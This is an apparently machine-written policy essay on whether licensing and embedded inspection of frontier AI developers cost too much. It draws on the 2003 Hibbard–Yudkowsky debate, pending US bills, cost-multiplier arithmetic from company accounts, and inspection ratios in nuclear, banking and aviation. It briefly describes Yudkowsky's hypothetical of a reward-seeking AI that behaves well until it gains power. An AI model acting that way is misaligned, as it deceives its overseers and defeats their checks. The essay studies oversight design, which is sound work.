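# The cost of licensing and inspecting AI developers, and whether it makes frontier projects infeasible

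## What licensing and inspection would require, and the argument that they cost too much

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable yet built. Its researchers and engineers gather text and other data, choose the model's structure, and train it on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They then train it further on particular tasks and on how to behave, test what it can do, and put it to use, often inside the company before offering it to customers. "Designers" here means everyone whose work shapes the system.

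Licensing and inspection would give people outside the company a say in how it develops its models. Supporters expect future models to be dangerous enough that a developer's own word about their safety should not suffice. One objection is that watching the work closely enough to be useful might take so many people, and so much of the designers' time, that nobody could afford to build the systems.

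### Four forms of oversight

Licensing requires a developer to get permission from an authority before training or releasing a covered model. The developer has to assemble evidence, submit it and wait for an answer, and the authority can refuse. A licence can cover a whole company, a single training run or the release of one model. The authority also needs to find out what the developer is doing, so it relies on inspection, in which people who answer to someone other than the developer examine the work.

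In a periodic audit, inspectors visit at intervals, typically once a year, and do not observe the company's work in between. On each visit they read documents, interview staff and check whether the company followed its safety plan.

Continuous supervision gives inspectors standing access to material such as test results, incident reports and the models themselves, so they can follow the work as it happens without having to sit with the designers.

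In embedded inspection, inspectors join the design team, hear the arguments for one design over another, and can object before a decision takes effect. This form of inspection ties the number of inspectors most directly to the number of designers, so the objection about cost applies most strongly to it.

The inspection ratio is the number of full-time inspectors per designer. If ten auditors each spend one month a year at a company with 1,000 designers, they amount to less than one full-time inspector, so the ratio is below one in a thousand. Assigning a full-time inspector to every designer would make the ratio one.

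Inspectors may be civil servants or employees of private firms. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private regulators and require regulated companies to buy their services. The inspector would then hold the licence, and the developer may not need one. Current American bills use both kinds of licence, so it is worth checking who must hold the licence under each bill.

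### Hibbard's proposal of 2003

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed embedded inspectors in May 2003, in an email argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that worked on how to build "friendly" AI that would stay benevolent as its abilities grew. The institute predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and trusted the most advanced projects to have the researchers best able to handle the problem. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that this was naive because corporations would build machines that pursue profit and governments would build machines that pursue power, whatever the researchers wanted. He called for a public agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, much as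 governments regulate cars and household chemicals.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, listing six assumptions that he saw behind Hibbard's politics and rejecting all of them. One was that government workers can look at an AI design and tell whether it is safe. Yudkowsky also knew of no guidelines he could write that would make a project safe if the researcher didn't understand enough to have written them without help.

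Hibbard pointed to nuclear power, where the public expects officials to judge designs. He added in his message of 11 May 2003 that Americans had doubted the safety of nuclear plants and decided, through democratic politics, to stop building new ones. He meant this as evidence that public control works, but it also suggests that regulated projects may not go ahead.

Two weeks later, in a message of 26 May 2003, Hibbard compared three policies: prohibiting AI, leaving it alone, or allowing it under regulation. He thought prohibition was technically impossible and unregulated AI was almost certainly unsafe. He argued that regulators would be able to understand designs because the designers would bear the burden of satisfying them. But he believed at the time that real machine intelligence was decades away and that regulating it so early would be counter-productive. He answered nine objections,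 none of them about money. The closest to a cost objection was that regulation would hobble the projects that cooperate while others race ahead. He replied in part that government experts could help designers more than hinder them.

Yudkowsky then issued a challenge to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. By his account, no advocate of AI regulation had yet done so.

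In his answer of 29 May 2003, Hibbard admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement, and said that professionals would need to refine his ideas. He proposed a rule for every machine that learns and runs at N or more operations per second. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only "reinforcement value", the quantity that its learning tries to increase. A separate algorithm, trained by experts in human behaviour, would recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Hibbard guessed that N might be 10^15. He wanted the threshold to leave out ordinary uses of computers but cover anything much more intelligent than a person. Harmless learning systems above the threshold could get exemptions case by case, with inspections to check how their owners used them, and courts would settle disputes.

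N determines how many projects need a licence, and such numbers quickly become outdated. In 2003 Hibbard gave a supercomputer running at 4 × 10^13 operations per second as an example of the kind of facility where he expected machine intelligence to appear. A single data-centre chip now reaches roughly 10^15.

He described two enforcement schemes. In the strict one, only a government project could develop learning machines above the threshold. He compared it to the Manhattan Project. Private contractors could take part, several designs could compete, and the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of each design. To find illegal projects, the authorities would monitor computing power and expert designers. Powerful chips would detect when somebody had joined them into large clusters, and would stop working unless the site had an inspection certificate. Police would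 cultivate informers. Treaties and an international inspectorate would extend the system abroad.

The less strict scheme keeps the government project and adds licensed projects outside it. Hibbard's licence would require inspectors to be embedded in the design teams and designers to convince those inspectors that the design complied with the rule. Licensed projects would also face the review under the National Academies.

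Hibbard's rule puts the burden of proof on designers. An inspector who remains unsure is reason enough to stop a project, whereas ordinary inspection lets it continue unless the inspector finds a fault. Designers would therefore spend time writing explanations and answering questions, which would add to the cost of the inspectors' wages. Hibbard expected enforcement to be necessary only until the "singularity", his term for the point at which machine intelligence rises very fast to very high levels, after which safe AI systems would take over the problem.

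Yudkowsky objected that the rule itself would be deadly, not that enforcing it would cost too much. He argued that a machine rewarded for signs of human happiness could satisfy its values by making vast numbers of tiny mannequins, and that it would appear to behave well until it had the power to make them. Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003 that a truly intelligent machine would learn what happiness consists of, such as family life, health, freedom and friends, and would not settle for an imitation. If Yudkowsky was right, though, a diligent embedded inspector could correctly find that a design obeyed the rule and so approve a disastrous machine.

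A ratio of one inspector to each designer is an illustration that keeps the arithmetic simple, since Hibbard did not say how many inspectors a design team would need. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005) called for public research money to accompany regulation, but gave no staffing figure either. Hibbard's later work put more weight on openness. *Open Source AI*, a 2008 workshop paper, argued that if nobody can prove a design safe, the next best thing is to let as many intelligent people as possible search it for flaws. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) called for developers to make the results of AI testing public. *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* (2023) opposed leaving the job to auditors who keep the details secret, arguing that the stakes were too high to trust any small group.

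### What is in force and what lawmakers propose

In American law, compulsory inspection has so far mainly meant periodic audits. Illinois SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent compliance audit every year from 2028. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* also covers two other state laws. California's, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical incidents and publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit severe risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Connecticut has also enacted a pilot scheme for private verifiers, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

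The federal government has relied on agreements with the companies. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Its main measures include having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

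Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation regime for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act relies on private inspectors. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, recounts that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, after releasing a 269-page draft in June that covered topics from research funding to teacher training. Under the July text, large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo annual independent audits. The largest, those above set levels of revenue and AI spending, would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation", a private body with a federal licence.

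*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece by amuse on X in favour of a tougher draft, describes two kinds of inspector. An auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework. A verifier judges whether following the framework as written would keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low, including when staff use the model inside the company. The June draft would require verifiers to monitor risk continuously and report to a federal AI centre at least twice a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

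A verifier could lose its licence if its work did not hold up in practice. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the verification model, praises this feature. Representative Josh Gottheimer doubts that private inspection is enough and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three federal proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. The July text would have overridden some state laws, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place.

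Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing bill, since developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see it as writing the Trump administration's current practice into law.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to Hibbard's proposal. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), though he opposes a general pause. His plan combines evaluators inside the laboratories with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Evaluators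 inside a company may still be less involved than Hibbard's "in the design team" would require, because they could easily see a design only after the designers have settled it.

None of the federal proposals was law in early December 2026. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their margins at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Trump, who could veto a bill, has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects opportunities for bipartisan legislation but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

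### The infeasibility argument

Different critics raise different parts of the complaint that oversight would cost too much. Put together, the parts make an argument with four premises:

1. Effective oversight of a frontier project needs many inspectors for each designer.
2. That many inspectors would multiply the cost of the project.
3. Developers could not bear the multiplied cost, or they would lose to rivals who avoid it.
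4. A cost that high settles the question against oversight.

Anyone who accepts all four should conclude that governments ought not to require this kind of oversight.

The claim about numbers starts from the difficulty of judging an AI design. Yudkowsky doubted that officials could do it at all. A milder doubt is that they could do it only with enough skilled people and enough time for each part of the system. Some supporters of oversight supply evidence for this. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. The Washington Examiner article defends private verifiers partly by arguing that tests to show a system is safe do not exist yet. Without a settled test, inspectors cannot work through a checklist and have to follow the reasoning behind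 each design. This involves a large volume of source code, design documents, training procedures, and the goals and instructions that owners give to their systems. Hibbard's burden of proof adds to the work, because someone competent has to weigh every argument the designers make.

The argument then turns from the number of inspectors to the cost multiplier, which is the cost of a project under oversight divided by its cost without oversight. People able to judge frontier designs could presumably earn a designer's salary, and designers would spend time explaining decisions to inspectors instead of designing. How much a larger payroll raises the project's total cost depends on the labour share, the part of the budget spent on people rather than on computing and energy.

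Under the third premise, a project can fail in two ways. The developer may run out of money. In its piece, amuse on X asks whether a new laboratory can understand its obligations, budget for them, "and meet them before its capital runs out". Or the developer may have enough money but still lose to a competitor that escapes inspection and so spends less or finishes sooner. Hibbard had to answer this hobbling objection in 2003. A developer's wealth doesn't answer it, because the objection doesn't depend on anyone going bankrupt.

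The last premise, about what a government should do, can be read in two ways. The first is that a rule no developer can afford to follow amounts to a ban, and a government that wants a ban should argue for one openly. The second is that developers could afford to comply, but the cost would outweigh the safety gained from inspections. Hibbard would have rejected both readings, because he put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1. Someone who shares that estimate can accept every premise about inspectors, budgets and rivals and still support inspections.

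## From inspectors per designer to a cost multiplier

Assigning one inspector to every designer would double the number of people on a project. It would double the cost only if the project spent all its money on people, but frontier developers spend more on computing than on staff.

### The formula

Suppose a project costs C without oversight and employs n designers, each costing w a year in salary, benefits and shares. If the designers are the whole payroll, the labour share s is n × w divided by C. A rule that demands r inspectors per designer adds r × n inspectors. If an inspector costs k times as much as a designer, the inspectors together cost r × n × k × w. Since n × w equals s × C, the extra cost is s × r × k × C. Dividing the new total by the old one gives the cost multiplier, M:

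M = 1 + s × r × k

With one inspector per designer (r = 1), the cost doubles (M = 2) only when s × k = 1. If inspectors and designers are paid equally, this requires s = 1, which means the project spends nothing on chips, electricity or buildings. A project that spends half its budget on people would double in cost only if inspectors cost twice as much as designers. In general, doubling the cost takes 1 / (s × k) inspectors per designer.

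M covers only the inspectors' own cost. Friction, the working time that designers lose to oversight, comes on top.

### Budgets from 2023

While European negotiators were settling the AI Act, the think tank The Future Society estimated budgets for models of several sizes in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It measured size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model of 10^24 operations would cost about €61 million, including €41 million for staff, so the labour share s is 68%. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 was €457 million, with a labour share of 9%, and a model of 10^26 operations would cost almost €2 billion, with a labour share of 2%.

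One inspector per designer at equal pay would give cost multipliers of about 1.68, 1.09 and 1.02. The multiplier falls because the inspectors cost €41 million in each case, while spending on hardware rises from one case to the next.

Part of this pattern comes from the method. The Future Society took OpenAI's reported staff costs for 2022, $89 million, assumed that half the staff worked on GPT-4, and used the resulting figure for every size of model. A developer building a model a hundred times larger would probably hire more people. Each model's budget also includes the full purchase price of its chips, on the grounds that developers are limited by the capital they can raise, but chips can be reused for later projects. If GPT-4's budget included only a quarter of the hardware cost, as it might with chips that last four years, it would fall to about €147 million. The labour share would rise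 to 28%, and M to 1.28.

### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

Company accounts now allow a better estimate. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock market listing, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.3 billion for the first nine months of the year, so operating costs were about $34.5 billion. Staff accounted for $4.86 billion of that, according to Teknofilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado*. The labour share is therefore 14%, and one inspector for every employee would give M = 1.14.

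That figure makes inspection look less expensive than it would be for a project that only builds a model, because the $34.5 billion includes the cost of serving customers and selling to them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Staff cost about $3.15 billion in the same six months. Counting the whole payroll but only the development computing gives a labour share of 35%, and M = 1.35. This estimate is high, because it treats every lawyer and salesperson as a designer.

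OpenAI's accounts are less detailed but support the same conclusion. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) first reported the audited figures. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier at the time, according to *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs). The remaining $8.59 billion covered researchers, other computing suppliers and everything else. Even if all of it had gone to staff, the labour share would have been 45%, so M for one inspector per designer could not have exceeded 1.45.

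However, Anthropic's figures leave out a good deal of pay, because some of its employees' share awards count as an expense only once the company has listed. Teknofilo reports that a listing on 30 September would have triggered a charge of $8.2 billion for work already done, with another $24.1 billion to follow over roughly two years. Spread evenly, that second charge is about $3 billion a quarter, compared with recorded staff costs of $1.7 billion in the third quarter. If development took two-thirds of computing that quarter, as it did in the first half of the year, the extra $3 billion would raise Anthropic's labour share from about 21% to 42%. Share awards don't use cash as salaries do, but they are still part of what the company pays for the work.

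The share of spending that goes to people seems to be falling. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic's computing bill has grown about fourfold a year since 2023 and OpenAI's about threefold. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that Anthropic's staff costs rose 3.5-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while its computing costs rose 4.8-fold. For every dollar of computing, Anthropic spent about 24 cents on staff in the third quarter of 2025 and 17 cents a year later. This drop is much more gradual than in the 2023 budgets, where payroll stays fixed however large the model.

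The table shows M at four inspection ratios, with inspectors and designers costing the same.

| Budget | Labour share | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society, 10^24 operations | 68% | 1.007 | 1.07 | 1.68 | 3.05 |
| The Future Society, GPT-4 | 9% | 1.001 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.27 |
| The Future Society, 10^26 operations | 2% | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Anthropic, all costs, January–September 2026 | 14% | 1.001 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.42 |
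| Anthropic, development only, January–June 2026 | at most 35% | 1.003 | 1.03 | 1.35 | 2.04 |
| OpenAI, research and development, 2025 | at most 45% | 1.004 | 1.04 | 1.45 | 2.34 |

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. A ratio of 0.01 inspectors per designer would mean 53 inspectors, at negligible cost to the company. A ratio of 0.1 would mean 530 inspectors and add about 3% to the cost of development. That cost would double only at around three inspectors per designer, or nearly 16,000 inspectors.

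The smallest project, at 10^24 operations, is the most exposed to inspectors' wages, but a licensing law might well exempt it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using training compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, partly because it tracks cost and so spares developers with little money. The AI Act's threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models is 10^25 operations. In The Future Society's budget for a project of that size, labour is 18% of the total. But Heim and Koessler also note that as computing gets cheaper, less wealthy developers will cross any fixed threshold. Their computing bills would be smaller, so wages would probably be a larger part of their budgets.

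The multiplier depends heavily on which costs C includes. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that this left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3. Suppose that a regulator sent 100 inspectors costing $200,000 each, or $20 million in total. The multiplier would be 4.3 if C were $6 million, but 1.04 if C were the cost of a full $500 million programme. Casper and colleagues exclude human labour from development cost, along with work done only to reduce risks to society. Those exclusions make sense for deciding which projects a law should cover, but C in this formula must include wages.

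### Inspectors who cost more than designers

Average pay at Anthropic is high enough that k could easily be below 1. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates that the company's staff cost $106,920 each per month in the third quarter. That is about $1.3 million a year, nearly two-thirds of it in shares. In 2023 The Future Society assumed that an outside evaluator would charge $3,000 a day, which comes to $660,000 over 220 working days, or a k of about 0.5.

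There are two reasons to expect a higher number. Inspectors can hardly accept shares in the company they inspect, so an employer who wanted to match a designer's total compensation would have to pay it all in cash. Inspectors also need support from the developer's staff. The Future Society estimates that a month of outside evaluation takes ten days of expert time, costing about €28,000, and one and a half of the developer's own staff to support the evaluators, costing about €34,000. If embedded inspectors needed support in the same proportion, k would be about 1.1. They might need less, because people who sit with a team every day learn where things are.

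So k = 1 looks like a fair working value. Inspectors' pay has little effect on M unless the ratio of inspectors to designers is high. If inspectors were so scarce that k rose to 2, M for Anthropic's development would rise from 1.35 to 1.69 with one inspector per designer, but only to 1.07 with one per ten designers.

### Inspectors who need computing

An inspector who doesn't trust a developer's test results may want to run the tests again, and this can cost far more than the inspector's salary. Let q be the amount of computing that inspectors use, as a fraction of what the project uses. If everything that isn't labour is computing, then:

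M = 1 + s × r × k + (1 − s) × q

On the GPT-4 budget, setting q at 10% adds 0.09 to the multiplier, the same amount that one inspector per designer adds. For the model of 10^26 operations it adds 0.10, nearly five times what one inspector per designer adds. Labour is a smaller share of that model's budget, so the inspectors' labour adds less to the multiplier and their computing adds more.

For Anthropic, 10% of development computing would have cost about $590 million in the first half of 2026, and 1% about $59 million. The true cost could be higher. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply, so inspections would take computing away from research or sales, or the company would have to rent more at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company named $5.0 billion of short-term computing,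 which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts, as one of the two main causes of its third-quarter loss.

Repeating a test usually means running a trained model, which should keep q small. If an authority insisted on retraining the model from scratch to confirm that the developer had described the process honestly, q would be near 1. At 10^26 operations, retraining would almost double the cost, not counting inspectors' pay.

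Designers also use a lot of computing at their desks. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that since April 2026, Anthropic's internal use of its own model, Claude, has been worth more each month than its staff costs, valuing Claude at customer prices and excluding pay in shares. Emberson finds similarly fast growth among OpenAI's researchers in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. An inspector expected to keep pace with these designers would need comparable tools. Part of what the accounts record as computing therefore grows with the number of people, as labour costs do, and the labour shares in the table are too low because they leave it out.

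### Inspectors who replace the developer's own staff

Frontier developers already employ people to look for dangers in their models, including "red teams" that attack a model to find its weaknesses. If inspectors took over some of this work, the developer could save money. If g is the amount saved per inspector, again as a fraction of a designer's cost, the wage part of the formula becomes s × r × (k − g). If each inspector replaces one equally expensive safety worker, g equals k and the multiplier is 1.

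A saving that large seems unlikely. The Future Society counted its new evaluation staff on top of existing red teams, which is the safer assumption. Much of an inspector's job is to check what the developer's safety staff have done, so the developer still needs those staff. Under Hibbard's licence, where designers must convince the inspectors, the developer might well hire more safety staff.

The baseline also depends on what a developer would do without a law. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, though the company wants other measures to slow AI development to apply across the industry. If a developer would have let some inspectors in anyway, the cost of those inspectors belongs in C, and the law adds less to the total.

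### When AI writes most of the code

All these calculations assume that the number of designers is a reasonable guide to how much there is to inspect, which is no longer true at Anthropic. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and the average amount of code added per engineer each day was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

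Suppose that in 2024 one inspector could follow the code of one engineer. An inspector who reads no faster today can follow about a forty-fifth of the code an engineer now produces. Keeping up would take 45 inspectors per engineer (r = 45), and with a labour share of 35%, the cost multiplier M would be nearly 17. If every employee counted as an engineer, Anthropic would need about 240,000 inspectors. Pointing to the labour share can't answer this version of the cost objection, because the work per designer can keep growing without limit.

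Smaller starting ratios also grow sharply. If one inspector for every ten engineers was enough in 2024, r would now be 4.5 and M about 2.6. If one per hundred was enough, r would be 0.45 and M about 1.16. A regulator therefore needs to know whether a ratio refers to people or to work. One inspector per designer adds at most a third to what Anthropic now spends on development, but each inspector may see only a small fraction of what the designer's AI agents produce.

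But lines of code are a crude measure of the work. Infobae notes that Anthropic does not define a "contribution" or disclose how much of the code goes into use without human changes. Some of it may be throwaway experiments that don't affect how the finished model behaves. Claude also runs experiments, produces training data and automates safety audits, all of which can shape the next model without appearing as code that engineers wrote. The work that matters for safety could therefore have grown by much less than 45-fold, or by more.

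Anthropic's own engineers also have to handle this volume of work, since they increasingly direct and review Claude's output instead of writing code line by line. If they can still judge the results properly, an inspector with the same skills and tools should be able to do so at a similar pace, and r need not rise to 45. If they can't, the company is building its models partly from work that nobody has understood. More inspectors would then be expensive, but because of a gap in the developer's own checking. AI systems might also do some of the inspectors' reading, though someone would have to check those systems too.

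Counting designers is also getting harder. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports the company's estimate of Claude's part in building its next models. If a designer is anyone whose work shapes the system, an AI agent that leads a research task seems to count as one, but developers start and stop agents by the thousand, and a rule could hardly assign an inspector to each. If the rule counted only humans, a developer that replaced half its designers with agents would need half as many inspectors, even though humans would be seeing less of the work.

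The number of inspectors could instead be based on the number of decisions about which data to train on, what behaviour to reward, when to start a large training run and whether to release the result. People still make these decisions. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it does not expect to be able to let Claude safely build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. An inspector can question whoever made a decision and ask to see the evidence behind it. The number of such decisions need not grow 45-fold because the code did, but no developer has published a count from which to calculate r.

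A simpler rule would set the inspection budget as a share of spending on computing. One per cent of Anthropic's spending on development computing in the first half of 2026 would have paid for about 180 inspectors at The Future Society's daily rate, or one for every 29 employees, and the cost multiplier would have been below 1.01. Replacing designers with AI agents would not shrink that budget, because the agents run on computing too. More efficient methods could shrink it, however, and Anthropic credits Claude with helping it find ways to train and run models with less computing. Under this rule, a developer that made a dangerous model cheaply would have to fund fewer inspectors.

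## How many inspectors other industries use, and what they cost

Governments have inspected nuclear plants, banks, aircraft and drugs for decades, usually with few inspectors compared with the number of people they oversee. The well-documented group that wrote the Space Shuttle's flight software had roughly as many checkers as designers. Whether effective AI oversight needs many inspectors per designer depends largely on which of these cases it resembles.

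### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. Each plant has at least two of these resident inspectors, and the NRC had about 150 in December 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has fixed the problems it has recorded. Employees can also bring safety concerns to them. A plant employs 500 to 800 people, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. With two resident inspectors, it has one for every 250 to 400 workers, an inspection ratio of 0.0025 to 0.004.

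Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit as well. The NRC staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) puts the standard programme at 2,012 hours of direct inspection a year for a site with two reactors. The agency assumes each employee works 1,481 productive hours a year, so those hours require about 1.4 full-time inspectors.

On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted for a reduced inspection programme that, with related changes, will cut inspection hours by 38%, according to the agency's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. About 1,250 hours would remain, less than one person's working year. Each plant will still have two resident inspectors, who will take over some of the visiting specialists' work.

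The staff justified the cut with 25 years of records. The yearly number of events that could have led to an accident fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2024, and emergency shutdowns have run at roughly half their early level since 2020, while inspection hours fell by only 7%. These trends can't show how much of the improvement came from inspection, since plants also upgraded equipment and improved maintenance. The staff conceded that even with decades of data they could not calculate exactly how many inspection hours a plant needs, so nobody is likely to be able to calculate the right number for AI developers in advance.

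The same review gives some support for keeping a few inspectors on site rather than sending a larger team periodically. Inspectors made 972 findings under the procedure that covers how well a plant finds and corrects its own problems, and 12 of these ranked above the lowest level of significance. The teams that visited every two years to examine this subject found none of the 12. Resident and regional inspectors were more likely to catch serious problems during their daily work and follow-up. This evidence covers only one procedure, and 12 is a small number.

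Plant owners pay for nearly all of this. The law requires the NRC to recover about 100% of its budget, less some excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets an annual fee of $5.554 million for each of 95 operating reactors. The agency expects another $158.6 million from the same owners for specific licensing and inspection work, which brings the total to about $686 million, or $7.2 million per reactor. Figures in NEI's *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025) imply that generating nuclear power cost about $24.5 billion in 2023, so the fees come to a little under 3% of that. The share would be lower if NEI included interest, depreciation and property taxes.

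At the NRC's hourly rate of $337, the old programme of 2,012 hours of inspection at the plant cost about $680,000 a year, only 5% of what a two-reactor site pays in fees. The rest of the fees pay for licence reviews, research, rule-writing and offices. The NRC's reactor safety programme has about 1,237 staff in direct roles, or 23 for each of the country's 54 plants, although some of them work on new reactor designs. That is one regulator for every 22 to 35 plant workers, roughly ten times the ratio for resident inspectors alone.

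Changes that the regulator orders can also cost owners more than its fees. Reactor owners' capital spending to meet regulatory requirements peaked at $2.52 billion in 2014, after the September 2001 attacks and the 2011 Fukushima accident led to new rules. That is more than three and a half times what owners now pay in fees, and it doesn't include the growth in the cost of building new plants. By 2023 this spending had fallen to $341 million.

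### Large banks

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, assigns a team to each of the largest bank holding companies. In 2014 the teams at the eight largest had 15 to 20 people each. The top tier still had eight companies at the end of 2024, according to the Fed's *Supervision and Regulation*. Together these companies employ more than a million people, so teams of that size would mean at most about one Fed supervisor for every 6,000 employees.

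More recent staffing figures cover the Fed's supervision division in Washington, not the teams at individual banks. Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025) reports that the division is due to shrink from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026. The Fed has also told examiners to concentrate on serious threats to a bank's soundness and give less priority to faults in procedure and paperwork, according to its *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026). Michael Barr, who previously led supervision at the Fed, argued that the staff cuts would make it harder to respond quickly and forcefully, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025). He objects that weak supervision has often come just before financial trouble, whereas the NRC could point to a long run of better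 results when it cut inspections.

The Fed doesn't ask its supervisors to follow everything a bank does, since twenty people cannot track the work of 200,000. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how supervisors mostly judge whether the bank has a sound process for finding and controlling its own risks. They read a steady flow of internal reports and meet managers regularly, sometimes to ask how the managers became comfortable with a decision. When an answer worries them, they examine the underlying data.

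This depends on banks having large control staffs. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told shareholders in 2014 that the bank would have added about 13,000 people to regulatory, compliance and control work in three years. That is about 5% of its workforce, and several hundred times the size of a Fed team. Counting only government supervisors therefore badly understates how many people check a bank.

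More supervisors do not always find more problems, and the problems they find are not always fixed. In 2012 traders in JPMorgan's chief investment office lost about $6 billion. The *New York Times* reported that year that about 40 examiners from the New York Fed and 70 from another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, worked inside the bank, but none worked in that unit's offices. Barr's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank counted 31 open supervisory findings at the bank, about three times the average for similar banks. A higher inspection ratio would have done little to help there, because supervisors had already identified many of the weaknesses but had not forced the bank to correct them in time.

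*Supervisory Assessment Fees* explains that, under a law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve charges large holding companies what it estimates their supervision costs. If each supervisor cost $500,000 a year, a team of 20 would cost $10 million, or about 0.01% of the more than $90 billion that JPMorgan spends annually.

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before an airline can fly it, but it leaves most of the checking to the manufacturers, authorising some of their employees to test components, review analyses and approve documents on its behalf. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in 2004 that people outside the FAA did more than 90% of its certification work.

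At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Boeing's airliner division employed roughly 60,000 people, so there was one delegated checker for every 40 employees but only one FAA official for every 1,300. Boeing paid the checkers, and if each had done only this work and cost $200,000 a year, it would have spent $300 million a year on them, or about half a per cent of the division's 2018 revenue.

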